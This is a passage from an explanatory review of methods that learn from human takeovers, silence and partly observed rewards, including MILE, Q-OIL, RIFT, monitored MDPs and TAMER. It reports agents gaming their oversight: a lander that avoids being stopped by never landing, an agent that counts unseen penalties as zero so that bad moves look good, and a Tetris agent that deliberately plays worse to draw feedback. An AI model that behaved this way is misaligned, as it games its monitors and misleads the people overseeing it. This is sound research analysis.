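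Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The limit is the supervisor's own shortfall plus δε/(1 − γ), where δ is how much worse than the supervisor's choice an action must be to prompt a takeover, ε is how often the robot's choices differ from the supervisor's, and γ is the discount factor. The second term grows in proportion to δ, so the guarantee weakens as the supervisor becomes more tolerant. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, the term is 5 when δ is 0.5 and 20 when δ is 2, on a scale where the highest possible total reward is 100.

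Other methods copy the robot's own behaviour wherever the supervisor let it continue. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, by Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), introduced Intervention-Weighted Regression (IWR), which weights each step according to whether the person or the robot was in control. *Robot Learning on the Job*, by Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), describes Sirius, which also gives less weight to the steps just before a takeover, on the grounds that the supervisor had lost trust in the robot by then. On real robots, Sirius's success rate was 27% higher than that of the best earlier methods.

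| Method | Steps the supervisor let pass | Steps just before a takeover | Supervisor's own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | ignores them | ignores them | copies them |
| Spencer and colleagues | scores them as good enough | scores the last 15 as bad | ranks them above the alternatives |
| RLIF | reward of 0 | reward of −1 for the last one | can use them as extra data |
| IWR | copies them | copies them | copies them, with a different weight |
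| Sirius | copies them | gives them little weight | gives them the most weight |

In Luo and colleagues' pen task, the supervisor took over less often as the robot improved, which they take as a sign that their model of the supervisor is reasonable. But their simulated supervisor never got bored, so it could only take over less if the robot got better. A human supervisor may also take over less after they stop paying attention, which can make the robot look more successful than it is. The drop in feedback to Cobot had the opposite effect, making it look like a failure when it may have been succeeding.

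### MILE's model of a takeover

Unlike these methods, MILE (Model-based Intervention Learning) models why the supervisor stays silent. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. Whether you step in depends on whether you expect the robot to hit the jar, whether the jar is glass or plastic, and how much effort stepping in would take.

The model has four parts:

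1. The supervisor has an action in mind, and is more likely to think of a good one. The probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value.
2. The supervisor predicts what the robot will do. This prediction is the supervisor's mental model of the robot, and it gives an average value for the robot's next action.
3. The expected gain from taking over is the value of the supervisor's action minus that average. The supervisor takes over with probability Φ(gain − c), where c is the effort of doing so. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so the probability is 50% when the gain equals the effort.
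4. The overall chance of a takeover is the average of this probability over the actions the supervisor might have in mind.

In symbols, where Q is the value of an action in situation s, π_h is the supervisor's policy and π̂ is the mental model:

P(takeover | s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) × Φ(Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) under π̂ − c)

Suppose the kitchen robot is about to put a cup in the drawer, and the supervisor's choice, the shelf, is better by 1.0. If the supervisor predicts this correctly and the effort of taking over is 0.5, the chance of a takeover is Φ(0.5), or 69%. If the supervisor has come to trust the robot and expects it to use the shelf most of the time, the perceived gain is only 0.2, and the chance drops to Φ(−0.3), or 38%. If the supervisor still sees the full gain but is tired, so that the effort rises to 2, the chance is Φ(−1), or 16%.

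Habituation can enter the model through trust, if the supervisor stops checking a familiar robot and relies on an outdated impression of it, or through effort, if another takeover has become a chore. The robot is no better in either case, so silence becomes less informative. The last column below gives the chance that the robot is doing well after one silence, assuming it is equally likely to be about to make this mistake or to do something the supervisor could not improve on. The numbers are invented.

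| Supervisor | Perceived gain when the robot errs | Effort | Chance of a takeover | Chance the robot is doing well, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1.0 | 0.5 | 69% | 69% |
| Trusting | 0.2 | 0.5 | 38% | 53% |
| Tired | 1.0 | 2 | 16% | 54% |
| Trusting and tired | 0.2 | 2 | 4% | 50% |

A tired supervisor who trusts the robot may be looking straight at it, but their silence provides about as little information as that of the absent trainer in the earlier calculation about attention.

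Supervisors could plausibly come to trust a robot more than its ability warrants. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that people who have corrected a robot may assume it will not make the same mistake twice. But many robots update their policy only after a batch of sessions, so a supervisor who corrects the drawer mistake in the morning and then looks away could miss the robot repeating it all afternoon.

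MILE's supervisor also has to decide, before seeing the robot's action, whether to take over. Korkmaz and Bıyık consider this more realistic for a robot that cannot announce every movement. A supervisor who does not take over is therefore approving the action they expected. If the robot has just changed for the worse, the supervisor may still be approving its old behaviour.

### How MILE learns, and how well

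MILE trains one neural network as the robot's policy and another as the supervisor's mental model. Half of the training objective is to predict when the supervisor took over, and half is to copy what the supervisor then did. Because the model ties the supervisor's choices to the values of the actions, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. The policy network can provide those probabilities, so no one has to supply the values.

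The designer sets the effort c by hand for each task. If the supervisor gets tired and the real effort rises, the model will predict too many takeovers. Training can correct this only by shrinking the estimated gain from taking over. It might change the mental model so that the supervisor appears to expect better behaviour. It might also change the policy to favour whatever the supervisor seemed to expect, in which case the robot would learn from the supervisor's tiredness that its mistakes were acceptable.

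Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a simulated lunar lander and three simulated robot-arm tasks, with only 15 episodes of supervised practice on each. It had the highest success rate on two tasks and tied for the highest on the other two, with HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius on the lander and with RLIF on inserting a peg. In a longer test with repeated rounds of training, it took no more than ten rounds to match its expert supervisor and then did better. However, the simulated supervisors followed MILE's own intervention model, which gave it an advantage over methods that make different assumptions about when supervisors intervene.

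A test with a real arm and a real person did not have this problem. The arm had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box. After four rounds of three attempts each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods showed little or no improvement over the policy they started with.

In the ten-person study, the model predicted takeovers better than a standard neural network and better than always guessing that there would be none. Participants watched three attempts before each experiment and saw the updated policy each time in the repeated rounds, which should have kept their expectations of the robot fairly accurate. Each person supervised only 15 attempts, and the takeover rate stayed around 30% to 40% throughout, so the study could not test what happens when supervisors become overconfident or tired. Korkmaz and Bıyık list the assumption that supervisors have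 an accurate mental model of the robot as a limitation. Another is that the model uses only the current situation, whereas people may wait to see whether a robot recovers.

### People step in when progress stalls

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found in *Q-OIL* that this second limitation matters a great deal. Eight people with experience operating robots each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers had separately trained a near-optimal policy for each task, so they could estimate the value of every situation and of every action in it.

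The quality of the robot's actions was nearly identical whether or not people intervened, which suggests that they were not responding to bad actions. The researchers measured quality as the value of the robot's action divided by that of the best one. Recent progress did differ, as the value of the robot's situation had typically levelled off or fallen in the steps before a takeover. This held for all eight participants and all three tasks.

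This is partly because these tasks give a reward only on completion, so the value of a situation depends on how many steps remain. If the discount factor is 0.99, an action that achieves nothing is still worth 99% as much as the best one, because it wastes only one step. Over twenty steps, though, an efficient robot increases the value of its situation by 22%, while a robot that achieves nothing doesn't increase it at all. The quality of a single action is therefore a poor measure of whether a robot is stuck.

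The instructions may also have contributed to the result. According to the paper's appendix, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers had told them to do this, the result partly reflects participants following instructions.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a model in which a takeover is likely whenever the value of the situation has improved by less than some threshold over the last few steps. They tested it on human data that they had not used to fit it:

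| Model | Share of predicted takeovers that happened | Share of actual takeovers it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 17.5% | 61% |
| Poor action | 11% | 45% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |

Progress is the better predictor, but these figures imply that supervisors still left the robot alone at about 83% of the moments when its progress was slow, compared with 95% of the others. If the robot was equally likely to be progressing or stalling, a single moment without a takeover would raise the chance that it was progressing only from 50% to 54%.

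This undermines any method that interprets silence one step at a time. Suppose the kitchen robot spends 40 steps knocking a cup against the edge of the shelf before the supervisor takes over. The supervisor was silent until then because they were waiting to see whether the robot would manage. Spencer and colleagues' method would mark the last 15 steps as bad and the first 25 as good enough. RLIF would penalise the last step and pass a shrinking share of the penalty back to the earlier steps. Sirius would copy any knocking that came too early to count as leading up to the takeover.

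A supervisor's silence is easier to interpret over a longer stretch of the robot's behaviour. If the robot picks up a cup and shelves it in the usual time while the supervisor watches, the supervisor has probably accepted the whole sequence, including an awkward grip in the middle. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes a related approach, in which the robot learns from comparisons between its behaviour before and after a correction.

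The takeovers were also less reliable than many methods assume. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant and task. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal. So a takeover, like silence, is weak evidence about whether the robot's last action was right.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, does not treat the absence of a takeover as feedback. The robot learns from a programmed reward for finishing the task, plus a bonus for the actions people take when they intervene. The bonus encourages the robot to explore similar actions, and has less influence as takeovers become rarer. Whether they become rarer because the robot has improved or because the supervisor has lost interest, the robot continues to learn from the programmed reward, as DQN-TAMER does after its trainer leaves.

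A two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts. A similar method without the bonus never completed the task and needed more help. Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn either within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. When Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the people with simulated supervisors who reacted to slow progress, the six methods ranked in the same order as before. Simulated supervisors who reacted to poor actions produced a different order, so tests that rely on them may favour the wrong methods.

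### A lander that stays off the ground

Even a supervisor who notices everything may object only to some kinds of failure. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a lunar lander whose supervisor stopped it whenever it was falling too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, so it received the highest possible reward without ever landing.

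Pronovost and colleagues consider the set of all policies that lead to the fewest takeovers. If the supervisor objects to every departure from the best policy, the set contains only that policy, and avoiding takeovers is the same as doing the task well. But the set contains nearly every policy, including many useless ones, if the supervisor objects to just one action in one situation. A supervisor who cares only about safety is closer to the second case. Supervisors who trust the robot, or who find taking over an effort, would also let more failures pass and so enlarge the set.

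The robot then needs another criterion for choosing among the policies in the set. Spencer and colleagues can leave the choice open when the user has no preference, as with a car that may take any smooth line round a corner. But the user of a lunar lander prefers some policies to others, and the robot cannot learn which ones from the user's silence.

Pronovost and colleagues' method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses the policy the robot had before the supervised training, which typically comes from imitating demonstrations. At each step the robot tries to maximise:

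−(chance of a takeover) − ω × (difference from the earlier policy)

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and ω is small (0.001 for the lander). The robot changes its earlier behavior where it leads to takeovers and otherwise tends to keep it. Since the earlier policy already included attempts to land, the lander learned to land slowly enough to satisfy the supervisor.

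The researchers also made the supervisor less reliable. In these tests, the supervisor reacted to actions clearly worse than the best one. The table shows how often the lander landed successfully after training.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the occasions for stepping in | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |

When the supervisor reacted at once and missed nothing, RIFT succeeded 99% of the time and RLIF a little under two-thirds. RIFT's tolerance of late takeovers is encouraging, since people seem to wait until the robot stalls before they take over.

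The result for missed takeovers is only limited evidence about habituation. Pronovost and colleagues tested no human supervisors, and their simulated supervisor missed occasions to take over at random. The average penalty for each bad action therefore shrank from 1 to 0.01, but it still fell on the same actions. The robot also trained for 2.5 million steps, which gave it many chances to be caught. A person who has grown used to one fault may overlook it every time and still react to everything else. That fault would then carry no penalty, however long the training lasted.

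RIFT also depends on what the earlier policy contains. In one test, the researchers gave it an earlier policy trained only to avoid takeovers. That policy landed successfully nearly half the time, and RIFT did not meaningfully improve it, because neither the policy nor the absence of takeovers provided any more information about landing.

Suppose the kitchen robot learned from its first demonstrations to put some cups in the drawer, and its supervisor has stopped noticing. With RIFT, the robot would keep the habit, because nothing counts against it. RLIF would give the robot no reason to keep or drop the habit. According to Pronovost and colleagues, RLIF in effect selects as randomly as possible among the policies that avoid takeovers. If the supervisor stopped stepping in altogether, every policy would avoid takeovers, and the robot would have no reason to put the cups away at all.

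## Agents that treat a missing reward as unknown

The lunar lander that stayed off the ground earned the highest possible reward because its reward depended only on the supervisor's takeovers. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the reward exists whether or not anyone delivers it. In the paper's example, a household robot spills water while its owner is out. The spill counts against the robot as much as it would have if the owner had been watching, but nobody scolds the robot, so it does not know its reward.

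### The environment and the monitor

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, with its states, actions and rewards. A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, splits this into two linked processes:

- The environment contains the task. Its states might include where the robot is and whether the floor is wet, and its rewards are the ones the owner would give if present.
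- The monitor determines whether the robot sees those rewards. It has its own states (the owner is in or out), its own actions (ask the owner to watch) and its own rewards, which are usually a price for being watched.

At each step, the monitor either shows the agent a number or returns ⊥, a symbol that means "unobserved". The agent's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of both kinds of reward:

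total = Σ γᵗ × (environment reward + monitor reward)

This sum includes environment rewards that the agent never sees. The monitor's state cannot change the environment's reward, so a robot gains nothing by spilling water where the owner won't look. But the robot can often influence whether it is watched, for example by asking or by moving to a room with a sensor.

The agent cannot add ⊥ to a total, so it still has to put something in its place.

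### Zero, skipping and a learned guess

Parisi and colleagues use an example with three places, A, B and C, to show what goes wrong when an agent treats a missing reward as zero. The agent moves at every step and can ask, without penalty, to see the reward for a move. Moving between A and B brings −10 in one direction and +2 in the other. Between B and C, the rewards are −1 and +1.

| Round trip | True reward | Recorded reward if ⊥ counts as zero and the agent asks only on the better move |
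|---|---|---|
| A and B | −8 | +2 |
| B and C | 0 | +1 |

An agent that counts ⊥ as zero will therefore move back and forth between A and B forever. Counting silence as zero made good behaviour look worse in Cobot's case, but here it makes bad behaviour look better, because the agent can avoid counting a penalty by not asking about it.

The researchers then tested several versions of Q-learning on a 3-by-3 grid. Reaching the goal added 1 to the agent's total, entering a penalty cell subtracted 10, and asking to see the reward subtracted 0.2 per step. The agent that counted ⊥ as zero walked straight over the penalty cells and asked only on the step that reached the goal. A run across one penalty cell would appear to earn 0.8 but would actually lose 9.2.

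Skipping the update when the reward is missing, as TAMER does, also failed. The agent learned only from moves it had asked about, so it kept asking at every step. In a version where a button switched the monitoring on and off, it moved at random whenever the monitoring was off. Skipping did little harm in the earlier kitchen example, but that robot could not control whether its trainer was watching.

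Only the reward model worked in every version. For each action in each situation, the agent keeps a running average of the rewards it has seen, and uses that average whenever it receives ⊥. Once it has lost 10 on a cell while monitored, it counts a loss of 10 for every later visit, monitored or not. It learned to reach the goal safely and to stop giving up reward to be monitored. Similarly, if a trainer says "bad" when the kitchen robot puts a cup in the drawer, then leaves the room, the robot would count the next ten cups it puts there as bad too.

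Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy if three conditions hold. The agent must be able to get from any situation to any other, it must be able to see every reward at least some of the time, and the monitor must show either the real reward or nothing. An agent that always saw the rewards learned faster, up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

### When a question is worth its price

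Before Mon-MDPs, researchers had studied a simpler problem called active reinforcement learning, in which the agent can see any reward by accepting a fixed deduction from its total reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020, first presented in 2016), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study how an agent should decide when to do this. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient. After 200 patients the treatments look almost equally good, and at some point another evaluation is not worth £5,000.

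The same reasoning applies to the kitchen robot, with invented numbers. It has 51 cups to put away and knows that a cup on the shelf is worth 0.6. A cup in the drawer is worth either 1 or 0, and the robot considers these equally likely. Without asking, it would put every cup on the shelf, since a cup in the drawer is worth 0.5 on average. But it can put one cup in the drawer and ask the trainer, whose answers are right 80% of the time.

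If the answer is "good", the drawer is now worth 0.8 on average, so the robot gains 0.2 on each of the 50 remaining cups, or 10 in total. If the answer is "bad", the robot goes back to using the shelf and gains nothing. The two answers are equally likely, so asking gains the robot 5 on average, minus the 0.1 it expects to lose by trying the drawer.

After one "good", a second question helps only if the answer is "bad", which has a 32% chance. A "bad" would return the drawer's value to 0.5, and the robot would then gain 0.1 on each of 49 cups by using the shelf instead.

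| Answers so far | Chance that the drawer is right | Value of one more answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4.9 |
| One "good" | 80% | 1.6 |
| Two "good" | 94% | 0 |

If each question carries a penalty of 2, the robot should ask once. If the penalty is 1, it should ask again after a "good". A third answer is worth nothing by itself because the robot would still favor the drawer even after a "bad". With fewer than 21 cups left after the trial, even the first question would not be worth a penalty of 2.

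Krueger and colleagues show that an agent facing the same choice repeatedly should ask all its questions at the start. If it doesn't ask now, it will know no more in the next round and will have fewer rounds left in which to use an answer. They also warn against valuing questions one at a time, as the table does. Two "bad" answers in a row would send the robot back to the shelf, so a third and fourth question together are worth about 0.35, although the third alone is worth nothing. Under their own rule, the agent estimates how many questions it would take to change its mind and multiplies that number by the penalty for each question. It keeps asking while the result is less than a set multiple of what it expects to lose by committing to its current favourite.

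An agent with a longer task must also choose what to ask about. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so there is no point in paying to learn how good that position is. Krueger and colleagues suggest a budget for each action:

number of questions = eagerness × rounds left × value of knowing ÷ price

If knowing an action's reward would add 0.1 to each of 50 remaining rounds, and each question subtracts 0.5, an agent with an eagerness of 1 would ask ten times. It would never ask about a step it cannot avoid, because knowing that step's reward has no value.

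Schulze and Evans's BAMCP++ algorithm simulates possible futures, including how the agent would use each answer. An earlier version rarely asked, because its simulated agents did not use what they had learned. On 25 small random problems, BAMCP++ scored 60.2 on average, compared with 55.7 for an agent that asked about each action the first few times. But on the largest problem, BAMCP++ scored 32.9 and the simpler agent 42.9, because BAMCP++ could simulate only a small fraction of the possible futures.

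### Agents that never ask

Many reinforcement learners explore optimistically. They assume that anything untested is good, try it, and lower their estimate if the reward is lower than expected. This fails when observing the reward carries a penalty. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one at the far end. The agent can see a coin's value only after pressing a button, which incurs a penalty. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one and has no reason to press the button. Since it never sees the coin's value, it never corrects its estimate and collects the small coin forever.

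Their algorithm, Directed Exploration-Exploitation, instead counts how often the agent has tried each combination of action and situation, including the monitor's state. It regularly sends the agent to the combination it has tried least, but does so less often as the counts grow. The kitchen robot would therefore try the drawer both when the trainer is present and when the trainer is away.

### Rewards that nobody will ever show

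Some rewards may stay hidden no matter how much the agent explores. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of supervisors who are never available in the evening. The paper calls such problems unsolvable because the agent cannot tell which of several possible tasks it faces, and a policy that is best for one may be terrible for another.

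Their answer is a minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if every reward the agent can never observe is as low as possible. Suppose that going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The minimax-optimal choice is to go up, even if the treasure is actually on the left.

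An agent that was pessimistic from the start would never discover which rewards it could observe. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the agent alternate between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, it looks for rewards it has never seen. In "optimize" episodes, it tries to do as well as it can while assuming the worst about those unseen rewards. The number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With base 2, about 10 of the first 1,000 episodes would be observe episodes, and about 20 of the first million.

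This algorithm clearly outperformed Directed Exploration-Exploitation on 43 of 48 test problems and did about as well on the other five. It also succeeded when the monitor, once switched on, revealed only 5% of rewards, which is about the share of Cobot's actions that drew a response from users. Knowing the monitor's rules in advance reduced the steps it needed by 30%. In the same test, the older algorithm kept visiting cells with a hidden penalty of 10 because it never revised its random initial guesses about them. The researchers acknowledge that pessimistic initial guesses would eventually have solved that problem.

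They also prove a limit on how many steps the agent will do noticeably worse than the minimax-optimal policy. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest chance of seeing an observable reward, so if a trainer responds one time in 20 instead of every time, the limit is 20 times as large.

### From watched plants to unwatched cacti

Assuming the worst about everything unseen would make a household robot nearly useless in any room without a supervisor. A person would guess that a plant in the bedroom needs water just like one in the kitchen. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) replaced the table of averages with a neural network that can make such guesses.

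The simulated robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for overwatering, 0.2 for spilling water on the floor and 0.2 for asking to see its reward. With the neural reward model, it quickly learned to water properly and stop asking. An agent that counted unobserved rewards (⊥) as zero never stopped asking, and one that skipped steps with unobserved rewards asked every time it watered a plant.

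In a second test, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. It watered the plants almost equally well in both halves, even though the problem is formally unsolvable.

The researchers then put cacti in the unwatched half, where watering one carried a penalty of 1. The robot watered them about as often as the other plants. It received no information that this was wrong, and its network had learned that watering plants was good.

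To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points, which can disagree about unfamiliar plants. The cautious robot repeatedly samples ten models and improves its policy according to the most pessimistic one, or the average of the five most pessimistic. Of the five new kinds of plant in the unwatched half, the original robot watered only one often, about four times per episode. The cautious robots watered that kind about a fifth as often, and still watered ordinary plants at least as much as before.

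### Planning for the trainer to leave

A reward model can only extend what the trainer has already taught. DQN-TAMER, as mentioned earlier, can also fall back on a programmed reward. Arakawa and colleagues gave the name "unsustainability" to the problem that a person may leave before the agent has finished learning. Their agent chooses the action with the highest combined score:

score = α_q × value from the programmed reward + α_h × predicted human feedback

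Both weights start at 1, but the agent multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step. The trainer's feedback therefore has 37% of its original weight after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000.

The researchers tested this in a maze and in a game where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. They stopped the simulated trainer's feedback after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER, which learns only from the trainer, then stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept improving and did best in both tasks.

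The schedule doesn't depend on when the trainer actually leaves, so the agent gradually discounts feedback even from a trainer who stays. It also discounts anything the trainer wanted that the programmed reward leaves out. If a programmer rewarded the kitchen robot only for clearing the counter, it would gradually stop distinguishing between putting the cups on the shelf and putting them in the drawer.

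Arakawa and colleagues also built a small robot car that learned from a person's facial expressions. It counted happiness as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. The classifier confused positive and negative expressions about 15% of the time, but the car still learned to get through a maze. Neutral expressions had no assigned value, so a bored trainer presumably gave the car no feedback.

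### A person is not a fixed monitor

Parisi and colleagues describe the monitor as a fixed process, like the environment. In their grid, the agent loses 0.2 in reward for the thousandth question, just as it does for the first. A person who has answered 999 questions may charge more for the next one, or stop answering. Krueger and colleagues note that keeping a person on call is costly, and suggest letting the person set the penalty for asking according to the situation.

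A monitor with fixed rules could in principle represent a person who gets tired. Its state can include the charge left in a device's battery, so it could also include a trainer's remaining patience, which would fall with each question and recover with rest. But the agent in a Mon-MDP observes the monitor's state at every step, and a trainer's patience can't be observed directly.

If the penalty for asking changes over time, that also affects when the agent should ask. Suppose the kitchen robot's first question carried a penalty of 1, but a second one straight afterwards would carry a penalty of 2. The second answer is worth only 1.6, so the robot should not ask yet. If the penalty falls back to 1 after ten more cups, the answer will still be worth about 1.2, so the robot should ask then. With a fixed penalty, it would never have a reason to wait like this. The cup-sorting robot that waited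 a minimum interval between requests roughly allowed for this, but its designers set the interval in advance.

People may not meet the truthfulness condition either. The trainers Ho and colleagues studied gave slightly smaller rewards each day for the same correct step. A reward model would lower its estimate of the step's value in response.

The running average also assumes that the chance of seeing a reward does not depend on its value. Suppose the kitchen robot puts ten cups on the shelf and chips one, and the trainer responds only to the chipped cup. If a good placement is worth 1 and a chipped cup −1, the true average is 0.8, but the robot's running average is −1.

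A minimax agent would have a similar problem with a trainer who never praises anything. It would never receive a reward for a correct action, so it would eventually assume the worst and rate correct actions as low as mistakes. This trainer's silence is the only evidence that an action was correct, but the minimax agent treats every silence as unknown. I-SABL, the algorithm that infers a trainer's habits, could learn that the silence meant approval.

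## A Tetris agent that plays worse when its trainer goes quiet

An agent in a monitored Markov decision process can accept a penalty to see its reward. An agent that learns from a trainer's key presses usually cannot request feedback, but the trainer is watching, and bad play is hard to ignore. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox and colleagues built a Tetris agent that chose worse moves whenever its trainer responded less often. They expected the worse moves to prompt more feedback, so that the agent would learn more. Later papers report that the agent did receive more feedback, but the evidence for this is weak.

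The paper describes two experiments with undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin. Both used TAMER agents, which predict the trainer's feedback for each move, meaning each choice of where to put the falling piece. The trainer could judge a move while the agent was placing the next piece. One key meant good and another meant bad, and repeated presses strengthened the score, up to 4 or down to −4. To measure learning, the researchers froze a copy of the agent after every 80 moves and had it play 20 games without a trainer, always choosing the move with the highest predicted feedback.

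### Teachers and critics

In the first experiment, 27 people knew that the agent was learning from them. The researchers told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of a learning agent, although the agent was learning from them too.

The authors' leading hypothesis was that the teachers would ease off once the agent played reasonably well, while the critics would have less reason to stop. If the critics had trained better agents, designers might have had to fool trainers to get the best results. Another hypothesis was that the teachers would be more engaged than the critics, give more feedback and train better agents.

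Over 720 moves, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents learned. The study could have missed a real difference by having too few people, so Knox and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well "no difference" and "a difference" predict the data. The data favoured "no difference" by 4.67 to 1 for feedback and 4.28 to 1 for learning. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now put the probability of no difference at 82% for feedback and 81% for learning. These figures depend on how large a difference the researchers considered plausible, and they used a standard setting for this.

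This is only a partial test of the idea that trainers fall silent because they are satisfied. The instructions told people which key to press if the agent had made a good or bad move, which covers nearly every move, and people responded very often, so the design left little chance to observe satisfied silence. MacGlashan and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that trainers taper their feedback, but its statistics compare the two groups over time and do not test whether feedback fell. If it did fall, it fell about as much among people who had nothing to teach, which would suggest boredom or habituation more than satisfaction with the agent.

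Knox and colleagues concluded that designers can be honest with trainers, since deceiving them brought no benefit.

### Worse moves after a missed response

For the second experiment, the researchers told people to press a key if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the agent. This lowered the usual rate of feedback and left more room for the agent's behaviour to raise it. There were three groups:

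- Greedy (19 people): the agent always took the move with the highest predicted feedback.
- Reactive (30 people): the agent tended to choose worse moves when its trainer's recent feedback was less frequent.
- Yoked (30 people): the researchers paired each person with someone in the reactive group. The agent followed the same rule, but used the partner's feedback frequency instead of its own trainer's.

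The yoked group was necessary because a reactive agent makes more bad moves than a greedy one and also makes them in response to its trainer's silence. Its trainer may give more feedback simply because there are more bad moves to punish. A yoked agent also plays badly, but its bad moves do not depend on what its own trainer has just done. Only a difference between the reactive and yoked groups would show that the timing of the bad moves matters.

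The agent measured feedback frequency with two running totals, *a* and *b*, which both start at zero. After each move it updates them:

- *a* = 0.2 × old *a*, plus 1 if the trainer responded
- *b* = 0.2 × old *b*, plus 1 in every case
- frequency = *a* / *b*

After three responses in a row, *a* and *b* are both 1.24, so the frequency is 1. If the trainer misses the next move, *a* falls to 0.248 while *b* becomes 1.248, and the frequency drops to about 0.2. A second miss lowers it to 0.04, but a single response then raises it to 0.81. For a trainer who responds to every other move, the frequency alternates between about 0.17 and 0.83.

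The agent was therefore reacting mainly to whether the trainer had judged the last move, and hardly at all to a gradual decline in feedback. It ranked the available moves by predicted feedback and chose at random among five of them: the best, the second-best, the one a quarter of the way down, the middle one and the worst. It was generally more likely to choose the worse moves when the feedback frequency was lower.

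Under this rule, the agent plays worse whenever the trainer goes silent, whatever the reason. If a trainer stops pressing keys because they are satisfied, the agent's play deteriorates, whereas COACH allows praise to fade once the agent has learned. If the trainer has left the room, the reactive agent keeps choosing bad moves that nobody sees.

### More feedback, but only in a subset

Knox and colleagues expected the reactive group to give the most feedback and the greedy group the least, and they expected the agents' skill to follow the same order. They analysed the results first for all trainers, then for only the successful ones.

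| | Everyone | Successful trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, reactive and yoked trainers | 19, 30 and 30 | 16, 10 and 10 |
| Feedback frequency | no significant differences | reactive higher than greedy, at marginal significance (p < 0.1) |
| Skill of the trained agents | greedy better than reactive (p = 0.015) and yoked (p = 0.024) | no significant differences |

Across all trainers, the tactic did not significantly increase feedback, and the agents learned less. The frozen copies always took the move they rated highest, so their lower scores reflect what the agents had learned, not the bad moves the agents made during training.

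The researchers analysed successful trainers separately because an agent that has learned almost nothing has a bad highest-ranked move anyway, so choosing another one will not look like a lapse. They kept trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines per game, and used the data from the third block of 80 moves onwards. Few agents scored near the cutoff, so it was not arbitrary. At the ninth test, 23 agents cleared no more than one line per game, 47 cleared more than 100, and only two cleared between 5 and 20.

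Among these trainers, the reactive group gave more feedback than the greedy group, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. In a second analysis, the two groups' confidence intervals overlapped slightly. The reactive group's average was also higher than the yoked group's, but the paper gives no significance level for that comparison, the one that would isolate the effect of timing.

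Selecting only successful trainers could also produce a difference in feedback by itself. Suppose that half the people in every group respond to 90% of moves and the other half to 60%, however the agent plays. If everyone succeeds with a greedy agent but only the frequent responders succeed with an agent that keeps making bad moves, the successful trainers' average response rate will be 75% in the first group and 90% in the second. Misbehaviour would then appear to increase feedback even though no trainer responded more often because of it.

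These numbers are invented, but the real ones fit the pattern. The analysis kept 16 of the 19 trainers in the greedy group but only 10 of 30 in each of the other groups, partly because it also dropped anyone whose partner had failed. Removing the less successful trainers raised average feedback in every group, and most in the two groups whose agents misbehaved.

Even the analysis of "everyone" left out nine people who had hardly responded (one greedy trainer, three reactive and five yoked) and six who completed fewer than 800 moves (one greedy, one reactive and four yoked). Misbehaviour may have put some of them off, but the imbalance could be chance, because the two misbehaving groups together were three times the size of the greedy group. Whatever the cause, the analysis left out the kind of trainer the tactic was meant to bring back, those who had almost stopped responding.

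### How later summaries describe the result

According to the paper's introduction, linking bad moves to the trainer's feedback increased the amount of feedback. The discussion is more careful and limits the effect of timing to successful trainers. The conclusion again attributes the increase to misbehaviour in general, and mentions successful trainers only when adding that the increase was greatest when the agent responded to its trainer.

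*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), which Knox co-wrote, summarises the finding as more feedback but lower performance, and *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* repeats this summary. The summary combines results from two separate analyses. Successful trainers gave more feedback, and agents learned less well across all trainers, but neither analysis found both effects.

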